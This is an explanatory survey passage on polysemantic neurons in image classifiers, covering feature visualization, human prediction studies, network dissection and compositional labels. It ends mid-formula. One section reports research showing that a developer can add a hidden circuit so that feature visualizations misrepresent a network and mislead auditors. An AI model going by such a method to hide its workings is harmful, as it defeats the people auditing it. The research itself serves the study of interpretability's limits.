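# Polysemantic neurons in vision networks and the later theory of superposition

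## What does it mean to explain a vision network neuron by neuron?

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label for it, such as "labrador retriever" or "grocery store". In the 2010s, image classifiers were usually convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of simple numerical layers whose settings come from training on labelled photographs. Such a network learns its rules for telling a labrador from a beagle in training, and nobody can read them directly off the millions of numbers that training produces. Neuron-level explanation is one attempt to recover those rules. A researcher works out, one neuron at a time, what in an image makes each of the network's internal units respond, and then describes the network as a collection of these units. Much of this work dates from between 2013 and 2020.

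### How an image becomes a layer of channels

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue. The first layer of a convolutional network slides a small window over this grid. At every position it multiplies the numbers inside the window by a fixed set of weights, adds up the products, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. One set of weights is a filter, and the grid of results that it produces is a channel. A layer has many filters, so it turns the three colour grids into a stack of many channels, and the next layer does to that stack what the first did to the colours. In symbols, the activation of one channel at position s is

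a(s) = max(0, b + Σ w(i, d) · x(i, s + d))

where x(i, ·) is channel i of the layer below, the sum runs over all those channels and over all offsets d inside the window, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b. Engineers call the max(0, …) step a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Without it, a stack of layers would collapse into one big weighted sum.

The grid shrinks in higher layers, often because the network keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, studied a version of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made convolutional classifiers popular. Its input images are 227 by 227 pixels. By the fifth layer only 6 by 6 positions remain, but each has 256 channels. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*,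 picture such an output as a cube of numbers, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. Because the same filter runs at every position, it is natural to treat a whole channel as one neuron with an activation at each position. "Unit" and "filter" are other names for the same thing, although some authors reserve "neuron" for a single cell of the cube.

At any one position in AlexNet's fifth layer, the 256 neurons' activations can be treated as a point in a 256-dimensional space, which *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) calls activation space. Each neuron is one of its axes, and a direction in the space is a weighted combination of neurons. If the neurons' activations are a₁, a₂, … and a direction has weights v₁, v₂, …, then the activation along that direction is v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + ⋯. A single neuron is the direction with one weight of 1 and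 the rest 0. Other directions can have a meaning too. *Feature Visualization* added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, and the image generated for the sum was a black-and-white mosaic.

### The hope of a list of detectors

The idea of understanding vision one cell at a time comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, present this experiment as the model for studying artificial networks. Researchers find the inputs that excite a unit most, called its preferred stimuli, and infer from them what the unit codes for. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow had set out the approach as a series of "dogmas"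 in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972). One was that anyone who wants to understand nervous function must study interactions between cells, rather than activity at any coarser or finer level. Another was that the senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active cells as possible.

The hope for a classifier is that each neuron detects one thing, so that a list of labeled neurons describes what the network has found in an image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* presents such a list in pictures, called a "semantic dictionary". It pairs each neuron with an image that activates the neuron strongly, and sorts the neurons by how active they are on a given photograph. Many of the pictures look like familiar things, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur. The researchers preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. For example, their network had several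 floppy-ear detectors, which differed in how droopy and how long the ear was and in what surrounded it. A network might also detect something that people recognize but have no word for, like the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. It is therefore useful to distinguish a concept, which is a property of the input that people can name, from a feature, which is a property that the network represents, whether or not it has a name.

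If neurons are detectors, the weights between them can be interpreted too. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a car detector in InceptionV1, a 2014 classifier also known as GoogLeNet. The neuron takes input from earlier neurons that detect wheels in the lower part of its receptive field and car windows in the upper part, which is close to how a person might define a car. After thousands of hours studying single neurons, they had come to believe that the typical neuron, or in some cases some other direction in activation space, is understandable. That belief rests heavily on one network. The demonstrations in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* use InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, and researchers were still trying to find out why in 2018.

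### Local and distributed coding

Describing a network as a list of detectors assumes that it uses a local representation, in which each entity has its own computing unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. These are the classic definitions from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986).

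Neuroscientists call the extreme case of local coding a grandmother cell, a neuron that responds only to one specific, complex and meaningful thing, such as one's grandmother. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the name to a tall tale that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In it, a brain surgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, and removes them from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy still remembers the blintzes he ate, but not who cooked them. Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same cells in 1967, calling them gnostic units. The opposite extreme is ensemble coding, in which one cell responds to wrinkles, another to white hair and another to several different old women, and only the combination identifies a particular grandmother. Barlow took a position between the two, suggesting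 a small group of "cardinal" cells because he thought one cell was too little for a percept.

The case that Hinton and colleagues made for distributed codes was largely one of economy. Suppose that a layer of units sits between the spelling of words and their meanings, and that a meaning is a set of elements. Each unit responds to w different words, each word activates u units, and every unit supports all the meaning elements of all its words. An element switches on only if every active unit supports it. The elements of the right word always pass this test. A wrong element passes by accident with probability

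f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

where p is the share of words whose meaning contains that element. With 20 words per unit, 10 units per word and elements that occur in one word in a hundred, the chance of a false element is about 2.5 in 100 million. If the elements occur in one word in ten, it rises to about 23 percent. Units can therefore serve many words at once, provided that each element of meaning is rare. The same condition returned decades later in the theory of superposition, which concerns layers that represent more features than they have dimensions.

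Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network of this kind on 20 words, with 20 units in the middle layer. It produced the right meaning 99.9 percent of the time. When they removed one middle unit, the error rate typically rose slightly for several words, but no word was lost entirely, unlike Portnoy's concept of his mother.

Whether a code is local or distributed depends on the concept in question. A layer with one neuron for floppy ears, one for snouts and one for fur has a local code for each of these features and a distributed code for "labrador". Each neuron in this layer is readable even though none stands for a labrador, so distributed coding does not by itself rule out neuron-level explanation. Such explanation becomes difficult when the individual neurons have no readable meaning, as in the word network, where each middle unit is used for an assortment of words.

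### Multifaceted and polysemantic neurons

Many neurons respond to images that look nothing like each other. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) pointed out in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that existing methods for visualizing a neuron assumed it detects only one type of feature, which cannot be true in general. For example, the output neuron for "grocery store" has to respond to both rows of produce and a storefront. They called such neurons multifaceted and reported finding them in every layer of an AlexNet-type network, with more facets in the higher layers.

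The glossary of *Zoom In* keeps "multifaceted" as the broad term and uses "polysemantic" for the troublesome cases, which are neurons that respond to several unrelated latent variables. A latent variable is an underlying fact about the scene, such as whether it contains a dog's head. The glossary calls a neuron that responds to only one latent variable "pure", which means the same as "monosemantic".

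One neuron in InceptionV1 detects dog heads in any pose. Left-facing and right-facing heads have few pixels in common, but the same thing, a dog head, causes the response in both cases, so the neuron is multifaceted without being polysemantic. The wiring supports this interpretation. Over three layers, the network has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, each of which inhibits the other, and the final neuron responds to either. Neuron 55 of layer mixed4e (4e:55) is polysemantic because it responds to the fronts of cars as well as to cat faces and cat legs, which could by themselves count as two facets of one thing.

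The definition depends on the word "unrelated", and deciding what counts as unrelated takes judgement. One neuron in *Feature Visualization* is activated by photographs of dogs and of a spoon, but this is not a clear case of polysemanticity, because the spoon has a colour and texture close to dog fur. The grocery-store neuron, by contrast, responds to artichokes and a shop facade, which have nothing visual in common but share a label that people chose. Counting the kinds of object that activate a neuron is therefore not enough to show whether it is polysemantic. One has to propose a single cause for the responses and check whether it accounts for all of them.

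### Five ways in which the explanation can fail

Objections to reading a network neuron by neuron often mix several complaints. Five of them need to be separated, because evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

1. A neuron responds to unrelated things. This is polysemanticity, and it leaves the list of detectors with entries such as "cats, or cars". It does more damage still to the reading of weights. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, Olah and colleagues note, the connection between them is effectively 25 connections, which nobody can consider individually.

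2. A concept needs many neurons. Agrawal and colleagues turned the grandmother cell into something measurable: a filter for cats should fire strongly on all cats (high recall) and on nothing else (high precision). In the fifth layer of AlexNet they found filters close to this standard for only a few of 20 object classes. Most classes took around 30 to 40 of the 256 filters to reach 90 percent of the performance of the full layer. This rules out one detector per class as the general scheme, but it leaves open whether each of those 30 or 40 filters detects a recognizable part or texture.

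3. Neurons are no more meaningful than arbitrary directions. Imagine that someone mixes the neurons of a layer with random weights, and that the images which most activate the mixture look as coherent as those for a real neuron. Coherent images would then be no reason to prefer neurons as the units of explanation. There is an architectural ground for expecting neurons to be special, because the ReLU acts on each of them separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions. How much difference this makes is a matter for experiment. The researchers behind *Feature Visualization* found that random directions often seem interpretable, though at a lower rate than neurons.

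4. A neuron's label does not predict its role in the network. A label records which inputs activate the neuron, whereas the role depends on what later layers do with the activation. One rough measure of the role, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses, multiplies a neuron's activation by the rate at which the output changes as that activation grows. A neuron with an excellent label can score close to zero. Olah and colleagues mention a sceptical literature according to which readable neurons matter less than unreadable ones, or researchers have misunderstood them. Their own reply, for neurons that detect curves, was to look at the wiring. The later neurons that draw on the curve detectors are ones for circles, spirals and other shapes that involve curves, and when the researchers set the weights of a curve detector by hand, the result behaved much like the original. That is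 far stronger evidence than a label, and it takes far more work.

5. The images used to explain a neuron misrepresent it. Here the fault may lie entirely in the evidence. If the ten images that most activate a filter all show cats, as Agrawal and colleagues remark, one still does not know how it responds to other cats. A photograph of a bird on a branch does not show whether the bird or the branch excited the neuron, and the nine top images that researchers commonly inspect may reflect only one of several things it responds to, according to the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues. Synthetic images help with the bird and the branch, since the optimization adds mainly what raises the activation, but it usually yields a single picture and so a single facet. A neuron for cats and cars whose nine strongest photographs all happen to show cats will pass for a cat detector.

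## What did pictures of a neuron's preferred input reveal?

Searching through photographs can only find what the dataset contains, so researchers also generate images by adjusting pixels until the picture strongly activates a chosen neuron. This is called activation maximization, or more commonly feature visualization. The resulting pictures shaped many researchers' intuitions about what neurons detect, and some were early evidence that certain neurons respond to unrelated things. Since 2020, experiments with human subjects have tested how much the pictures help people understand what a neuron responds to.

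### Optimizing an image

Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others introduced the method in 2009. In the notation of the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, and the aim is to find

x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)]

where R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural. The usual way to search is to start from random noise and work out how a small change to each pixel would change the score. Every pixel then moves a little in the direction that raises it:

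x(t+1) = x(t) + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x

The constants ε₁ and ε₂ set the step sizes, and the loop stops when the activation is high enough or after a fixed number of steps. Training a network works in much the same way, except that it changes the weights instead of the images.

Without the penalty, the result is usually noise. The survey shows an image that an AlexNet-type network classifies as a bell pepper, although it looks like coloured static. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the problem to the architecture. Layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the optimization amplifies. Common remedies penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, blur the image between steps, or shift and rotate it slightly so that only robust patterns remain. A stronger remedy is to generate the picture with a second network trained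 to produce realistic images. This gives the most photorealistic results but makes it unclear which parts come from the neuron and which from the generator. Any legible picture of a neuron therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of what images should look like.

The formula also specifies a single best image. Runs that start from different random noise often end in similar pictures, so repeating the search does not reliably reveal a neuron's other triggers. If cats excite a neuron slightly more than cars do, every run may produce a cat. Different parts of the image may also develop towards different triggers. Nguyen and colleagues suspected in 2016 that earlier pictures for "bell pepper" had odd mixtures of colours and fragments because the optimization was not constrained to produce either a red pepper or a green one.

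### Starting from clusters of photographs

Their solution was to choose the starting point. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Collect images that the neuron should respond to. For an output neuron, these are the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its class. For a hidden neuron, they are the 1,000 images or image patches, from a set of 50,000 photographs, that activate it most.
2. Run each image through the network and record its code, which is the list of activations in one layer. For output neurons this is a late layer with 4,096 neurons, and for hidden neurons it is the neuron's own layer.
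3. Compress each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the codes vary most. Then arrange the codes on a flat map with t-SNE, an algorithm that puts similar items close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters.
5. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, which gives a blurry picture.
6. Run activation maximization from each blurry picture instead of from noise.

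The method worked well for output neurons. The "movie theater" neuron yielded images of rows of seats and of a facade by day and by night, and the "bow tie" neuron yielded ties on a plain background, on people and on cats. In a side experiment, the researchers started from blends of two photographs from different clusters, and the optimization generally produced one facet or the other rather than a hybrid. However, the result did not always match the starting image. Starting from a stuffed pepper produced a whole one, either because the network had never learned to associate stuffing with peppers or because whole peppers were easier for the optimization to reach. The method also cannot show how many facets a neuron has, because the researchers set the number of clusters by hand.

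In the first two hidden layers, neurons had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the pictures for one neuron differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour. In deeper layers they differed in the number of objects, and eventually in the kind of object. The evidence is a display of hand-picked neurons, so it illustrates a trend but does not measure it.

This finding is compatible with a result from two years later that seems to contradict it, because the two studies define facets differently. *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sadeghi, 2018) took the 100 images that most activated each convolutional neuron in VGG16, another classifier, and counted how many object classes they came from. By this count, neurons in the lower layers were more multifaceted, and the proportion of "single-faceted" neurons rose with depth. But an edge detector may respond to the same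 edge in a hundred kinds of object, which gives it many classes but only one visual facet. Sadeghi also left out the layers where Nguyen and colleagues had found the strangest neurons.

### The turtle and the diver

Those layers are the three fully connected ones at the end of AlexNet, where each neuron takes input from the whole layer below instead of a small window. The first two are hidden, and the last contains the output neurons. Neurons in these two hidden layers often seemed to be an "amalgam" of very different high-level concepts, which, as far as Nguyen and colleagues knew, nobody had reported before.

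The picture optimized for one of them looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated it most included turtles, divers, whales and sharks, so it may have been a neuron for things underwater, which would make it multifaceted but not polysemantic. But its 1,000 strongest photographs also included bells, human faces and trucks. The clustering did not help to separate them. Even when the optimization started from an average of faces or of vehicles, it drifted back to something like a turtle in goggles. For a neighbouring neuron, the optimization turned both a photocopier and a truck into a yellow dog.

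The researchers offered two explanations, which could both be true. The clusters might be impure, so that a finer division would separate turtles from divers. Or the neurons might really respond to a mix of things, or represent abstract concepts, because the output layer uses them to recognize many classes.

To decide between these explanations, they tried two methods that mark which pixels of a photograph are responsible for a neuron's activation. Deconvolution, which traces the activation backwards through the layers, gave images too noisy to interpret. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the activation among the pixels according to their contribution, highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, but also those of a bell, human heads and car wheels. A neuron that responds to all these kinds of object would give this result, but so would one that responds to a curved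 outline vaguely like a pair of goggles, which most of the photographs contained. In the second case, the neuron responds to one simple feature and only seems to respond to a mixture because people describe the photographs by the objects in them. The neuron could also be a fragment of a distributed code, with no meaning of its own. The 2016 experiments could not rule out any of these three explanations.

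### Neuron 4e:55

A year later, *Feature Visualization* described the clustering approach as having had limited success and proposed a simpler one. It optimizes several images at once and rewards them for being different. For each image, the researchers compute a table G, whose entry for channels i and j is the product of the two channels' activations, summed over all positions. The table records which channels are active together, but not where, and so captures something like the texture or style of the image. The diversity term is

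C = − Σ cos(G_a, G_b)

where the sum runs over all pairs of different images a and b, and cos measures how similar two tables are. The optimization maximizes C together with the activations, so it gains nothing from drawing the same thing in a different corner.

One neuron responded to photographs of dogs and of a spoon. The ordinary method gave a picture with two eyes and some downward curves, as if the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested it detected fur instead. Another neuron turned out to respond to many kinds of ball. In both cases the diverse pictures changed or broadened the label, but a single label still described each neuron.

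The pictures for neuron 4e:55, by contrast, showed cats, foxes and cars. The article called neurons of this sort "strange mixtures of ideas", and concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. It then considered combinations of neurons, but the researchers had almost no clue how to find the meaningful ones. The example also extended the problem to a convolutional layer, whereas the apparent amalgams reported in 2016 were in fully connected layers. And no single property as obvious as "underwater" unites a cat's face with the body of a car.

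A diversity term can also mislead. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that pushing the pictures to differ can add unrelated details, such as stray eyes. The 2019 survey adds that nobody knows how different the pictures should be, or which measure of similarity to use. When a car appears in one of the pictures, researchers therefore still need to check how the neuron responds to photographs of cars.

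### Can people predict a neuron from its pictures?

If a picture explains a neuron, someone who has seen it should be able to guess which new images will activate the neuron. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Some trials used synthetic reference images, made by the method of *Feature Visualization*, and others used ordinary photographs.

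The researchers had intended the photographs as a baseline for the synthetic images to beat. Participants were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs, where guessing would give 50 percent. They also answered faster and more confidently with photographs. The gap persisted when participants saw only one reference image (65 percent with a synthetic image, 73 percent with a photograph). Experts did no better than lay people, and participants scored only slightly better on neurons hand-picked for interpretability than on random ones. The laboratory experiments were small, with 10 and 23 participants, and used the most extreme photographs as questions to make the task as easy as possible.

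The task unfairly favours photographs. A participant who has seen nine photographs of birds can correctly choose the new photograph with a bird in it without knowing what about the birds excites the neuron. Synthetic images are supposed to remove that ambiguity. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore took one strongly activating photograph and covered a square patch in a different place on each of two copies. Participants had to say which copy activated the neuron more.

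In this test of 323 crowd workers, participants shown the synthetic images were about 67 percent accurate. Accuracy was 66 or 67 percent with photographs, with a mixture of both, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the important patch. Participants given no reference images scored 60 percent. A simple rule, such as choosing the copy in which the main object remains visible, scored 63 percent. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd. A square patch cannot always cover just the relevant feature, which may have lowered all the scores. Still, the test did not support the claim that synthetic images reveal causes better than photographs.

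In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first kind of test on 767 neurons from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. This is evidence against the idea that InceptionV1 was an unlucky choice or too small, and that larger networks might have enough neurons to give each feature its own. Photographs beat synthetic images in every network where the researchers tested both, even though they had tuned the diversity term separately for each neuron.

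Accuracy with photographs as references was around 80 percent, but it depended on using extreme test images. For two of the networks, the researchers used slightly less extreme test images, from the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. Accuracy then fell sharply with photographs as references and came close to chance with synthetic images. The researchers rejected the idea that the milder images belonged to a separate mode of behaviour, because the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. But a distribution like that does not exclude a second trigger. If cats occupy the top of a neuron's range and cars the middle, the two can overlap in one smooth curve, and a participant who has seen only cats will not know how to answer a question about a car.

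A high score does not show that a neuron has one meaning. Someone who sees five cats and four cars among the reference images will easily choose a car over a landscape. The scores measure whether people can predict a neuron's response near its extremes, so a neuron that responds to a clear mixture may score higher than one that responds to a single unfamiliar texture.

Human tests are also expensive. Covering all of the roughly seven thousand neurons in InceptionV1 would have cost about 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity of a test image q to a set of reference images E, with plus and minus signs marking strongly and weakly activating images. The estimated probability of a right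 answer is

p = σ( α · [ s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and α is a constant fitted to a small share of the human data. Averaged over 20 trials per neuron, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores, close to the 0.82 that random noise in those scores would allow. It also correctly predicted which untested neurons people would find easiest and hardest. Applied to more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks, it showed that more accurate classifiers tend to have less interpretable neurons.

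### Pictures that are not about photographs

People may have had limited success because they misunderstood accurate pictures, but *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) argues that the pictures themselves can misrepresent how a network treats natural images.

The researchers first showed that a developer can deliberately falsify these pictures. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from images being optimized, which is easy because optimization starts from noise. On photographs, a "feather" neuron still responded to feathers. During optimization, the circuit substituted a different neuron's activation, so the picture showed, for example, a donut. A variant of the method could produce the Mona Lisa instead. When the researchers manipulated the whole output layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from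 69.1 to 68.7 percent. In a second network, they made the pictures for all 512 neurons in a layer nearly identical with no loss of accuracy. An outsider auditing a network therefore cannot rely on these pictures if the developer has something to hide.

The second experiment matters more for the earlier studies because, like them, it used a network that nobody had sabotaged. Geirhos and colleagues optimized images for the output neurons of InceptionV1, whose classes are known, and compared the activations these images caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as two photographs of different classes. The score was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Until then, an optimized cat resembled photographs of cats no more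 than photographs of airplanes did. Optimized images therefore activate the same output neuron as photographs, but largely through different processing. Differences in the earliest layers may be harmless, since a picture can show a cat without natural textures, but the mismatch extended into the middle layers, where neurons are supposed to detect parts of objects.

The third argument is a mathematical proof by Geirhos and colleagues. Suppose someone knows which images make a neuron most and least active, and its activation on each, and must predict its activation on any other image. Guessing the midpoint of the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for any network there is another with the same two extreme images on which the rule is wrong by at least half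 the range. A better guarantee requires strong prior knowledge about the function, for example that it is a straight line in one variable.

The theorem describes the worst case. Participants predicted neurons better than chance, so trained networks must be more regular than the theorem requires. But accuracy collapsed at the 99th percentile for both photographs and synthetic images, as one would expect if a function's peak reveals little about its slopes. *Don't trust your eyes* recommends using the pictures to explore rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with other evidence. By that standard, the pictures of 4e:55 were a good use of the method, because they raised a possibility that researchers could then test with photographs and other evidence.

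### Newer pictures, and splitting the neuron first

Researchers have continued to work on better pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a repeat of the covered-patch test with 174 participants and three networks, including a vision transformer, a newer architecture that processes an image as a set of patches. The test included a newer method called MACO, and the choice of visualization significantly affected how often participants were right. *VITAL* (2025) compared its own method with MACO and others in a study with 58 people. Its pictures received about ten times as many high ratings for how well they matched a word or a neuron's top photographs. However, matching the top photographs is a different goal from prediction, and a picture that matches them also omits whatever they omit.

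Other researchers now separate a neuron's concepts before visualizing them. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) notes that existing visualization methods cannot show several concepts at once. It identifies polysemantic channels and rewrites each one as several channels that respond to one concept each, so that ordinary activation maximization can visualize the concepts individually. *DUNE* (2026) starts with a neuron's strongest activations, as the 2016 algorithm did, but it collects positions within images instead of whole images, so two regions of one image can count as evidence for two concepts. The method relies on all the concepts appearing among the k strongest activations, so a small k can miss a concept that activates the neuron only moderately. Increasing k covers a wider range of activation strengths and may bring in more concepts.

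## How much could network dissection label, and what did its labels hide?

Someone still has to look at a picture of a neuron's preferred input and name what it shows. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this step with a large set of photographs in which concepts such as cats, wheels and striped surfaces were already marked. The method finds the image regions where a neuron is most active and labels the neuron with the marked concept that best overlaps them. This let researchers label whole layers and compare networks by how many concepts their neurons detected. But the method reports only one concept per neuron and uses only the strongest half percent of each neuron's activations. Studies that dropped these restrictions found many neurons with mixed responses.

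### Labelling a neuron by overlap

The marked photographs come from Broden, a dataset the researchers assembled from five existing ones. It covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, whole objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

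Labelling a neuron takes five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the neuron's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the annotated image, filling in values between neighbouring positions.
4. Mark every pixel where the activation is above the threshold. These pixels are the neuron's mask.
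5. Score the mask against every concept and keep the concept with the highest score.

The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. For neuron k and concept c,

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where M_k(x) is the neuron's mask on image x, L_c(x) is the region labelled with the concept, and the bars count pixels. The sums run over all images that have labels of the same category as c, such as colours or objects. A neuron therefore loses points both for firing outside the concept and for missing examples of it.

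Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector for a concept if its score for that concept was above 0.04. This standard is lenient, because a mask and a concept that cover equal areas need to share only about 8 percent of their pixels to reach it. But a much stricter cut-off would exclude common concepts, because the masks are so small. A mask that covers 0.5 percent of the pixels and lies entirely within a sky that covers 10 percent scores only 0.05. The researchers reported that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

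Suppose that a neuron's mask covers 100 pixels. Of these, 30 lie on a cat that covers 60 pixels, 20 lie on a separate car that covers 50, and the rest lie on neither. The scores are:

- cat: 30 / (100 + 60 − 30) = 0.23
- car: 20 / (100 + 50 − 20) = 0.15
- cat OR car: 50 / (100 + 110 − 50) = 0.31

Both concepts easily pass the cut-off, but dissection reports only "cat" because Bau and colleagues kept only the top-ranked label for their analysis, though they acknowledged that one neuron might detect several concepts. The combination fits this neuron better than either concept alone, but the method doesn't test combinations.

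Reporting every concept above the cut-off would not have measured polysemanticity either, because a neuron that detects only the legs of black cats might score above it for "cat", "leg" and "black".

### Did people accept the labels?

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the work, describes how the researchers compared their labels with human descriptions of neurons in a version of AlexNet trained to recognize places. For an earlier study, three people had written a short phrase for each neuron after looking at the image patches that activated it most. Other raters then judged whether the phrase was valid, and the neuron counted as interpretable if it was. Finally, raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and said whether a given phrase described most of them. They did not know whether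 the phrase came from a person or from dissection.

In the fifth and last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 neurons counted as interpretable. For these neurons, raters accepted 71 percent of the dissection labels and 91 percent of the human ones. Dissection found an acceptable label for about 138 neurons, slightly more than half the layer. It did worse in the first layer, where raters accepted 37 percent of its labels and 82 percent of the human ones.

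Some of the failures came from dissection's vocabulary or matching, not from the neurons. For texture neurons in the fifth layer, raters accepted only 39 percent of the dissection labels but 96 percent of the human ones, so people could describe what these neurons responded to. In the fourth layer, dissection labelled one neuron "chequered", while people described it as a window detector.

The ratings show that people can describe what many neurons respond to most strongly, but, like the prediction tests, they cannot establish that a neuron has only one meaning. If eight of the 15 patches show cats and seven show cars, a careful rater should still accept "cat". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, sets a higher standard. The neuron should respond whenever its concept is present and not otherwise, and manipulating it should shift the network's output towards or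 away from that concept. Ratings of the top patches can reveal some responses to other things, but they do not test whether the neuron responds whenever the concept is present or how manipulating it affects the output.

Bau and colleagues also found neurons that responded to more than one kind of thing. In a GoogLeNet trained on photographs of places, neuron 225 of layer 4e responded to horses and dogs, and neuron 759 to white ellipsoids and jets. They described these as "concept generalizations". This is reasonable, since horses and dogs are both four-legged animals and a jet has a long white body. But they showed only a few top images for each neuron and did not test whether a single property explained both responses. Neuron 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars, is in the same layer of a GoogLeNet that was trained differently.

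### Do wider layers have more detectors?

If neurons have several meanings because there are too few of them, adding neurons should give each one fewer meanings. Bau and colleagues tested how a layer's width affects its number of unique detectors, counted as the different concepts that at least one neuron in the layer detects. They also used this count to compare individual neurons to random directions.

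Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripled the fifth layer from 256 to 768 neurons, and connected its averaged activations directly to the output. After training on photographs of places, this network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard AlexNet but had many more unique detectors in the fifth layer. When they also tripled every earlier layer except the first, accuracy was about half a point higher than in the standard network, and the number of unique detectors rose in all the convolutional layers. Widening the fifth layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, did not significantly increase the number of unique concepts.

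The researchers suggested that the plateau may have arisen because AlexNet could not separate more concepts, or because additional concepts would not help it recognize places. The measure may also be responsible, because a new neuron adds nothing to the count if its best label is already in use or if it detects something not in Broden.

The widened network also lacked the standard network's fully connected layers, so the initial gain may not come from width alone. And since dissection keeps only the best label for each neuron, a neuron that detects both cats and cars counts as one detector, just like one that detects only cats. The count therefore cannot be used to tell whether individual neurons had fewer meanings.

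### Formulas instead of single words

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the mask and the IoU score but allowed a label to combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so their search starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept, and keeps the ten best results, repeating this until the formulas reach a maximum length. This procedure, called beam search, can miss the best formula if the shorter formulas it builds on score poorly. La Rosa and Gilpin took up this problem in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025).

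Mu and Andreas studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a newer classifier trained to recognize places. Dissection labels neuron 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raises the IoU to 0.17. The formula includes baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and similar places, and excludes football fields. The neuron seems to detect sports grounds in general, so the single label was too narrow. Another neuron fits the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

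Single-concept labels also hid differences between neurons. Dissection labeled 15 neurons in this layer "pool table" and 12 "house", and only 42 percent of the concepts it used were assigned to just one neuron. When the labels were formulas of three concepts, 97 percent were unique. Some of this increase is inevitable, since longer formulas are less likely to match by chance.

A better score is not enough to show that a neuron has several meanings. Let I be the number of pixels that the mask shares with the current formula and U the number that the two cover together. Now add "OR" and a new concept that covers s pixels, none of which the formula already includes, and let the mask cover i of them. The new score is

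(I + i) / (U + s − i)

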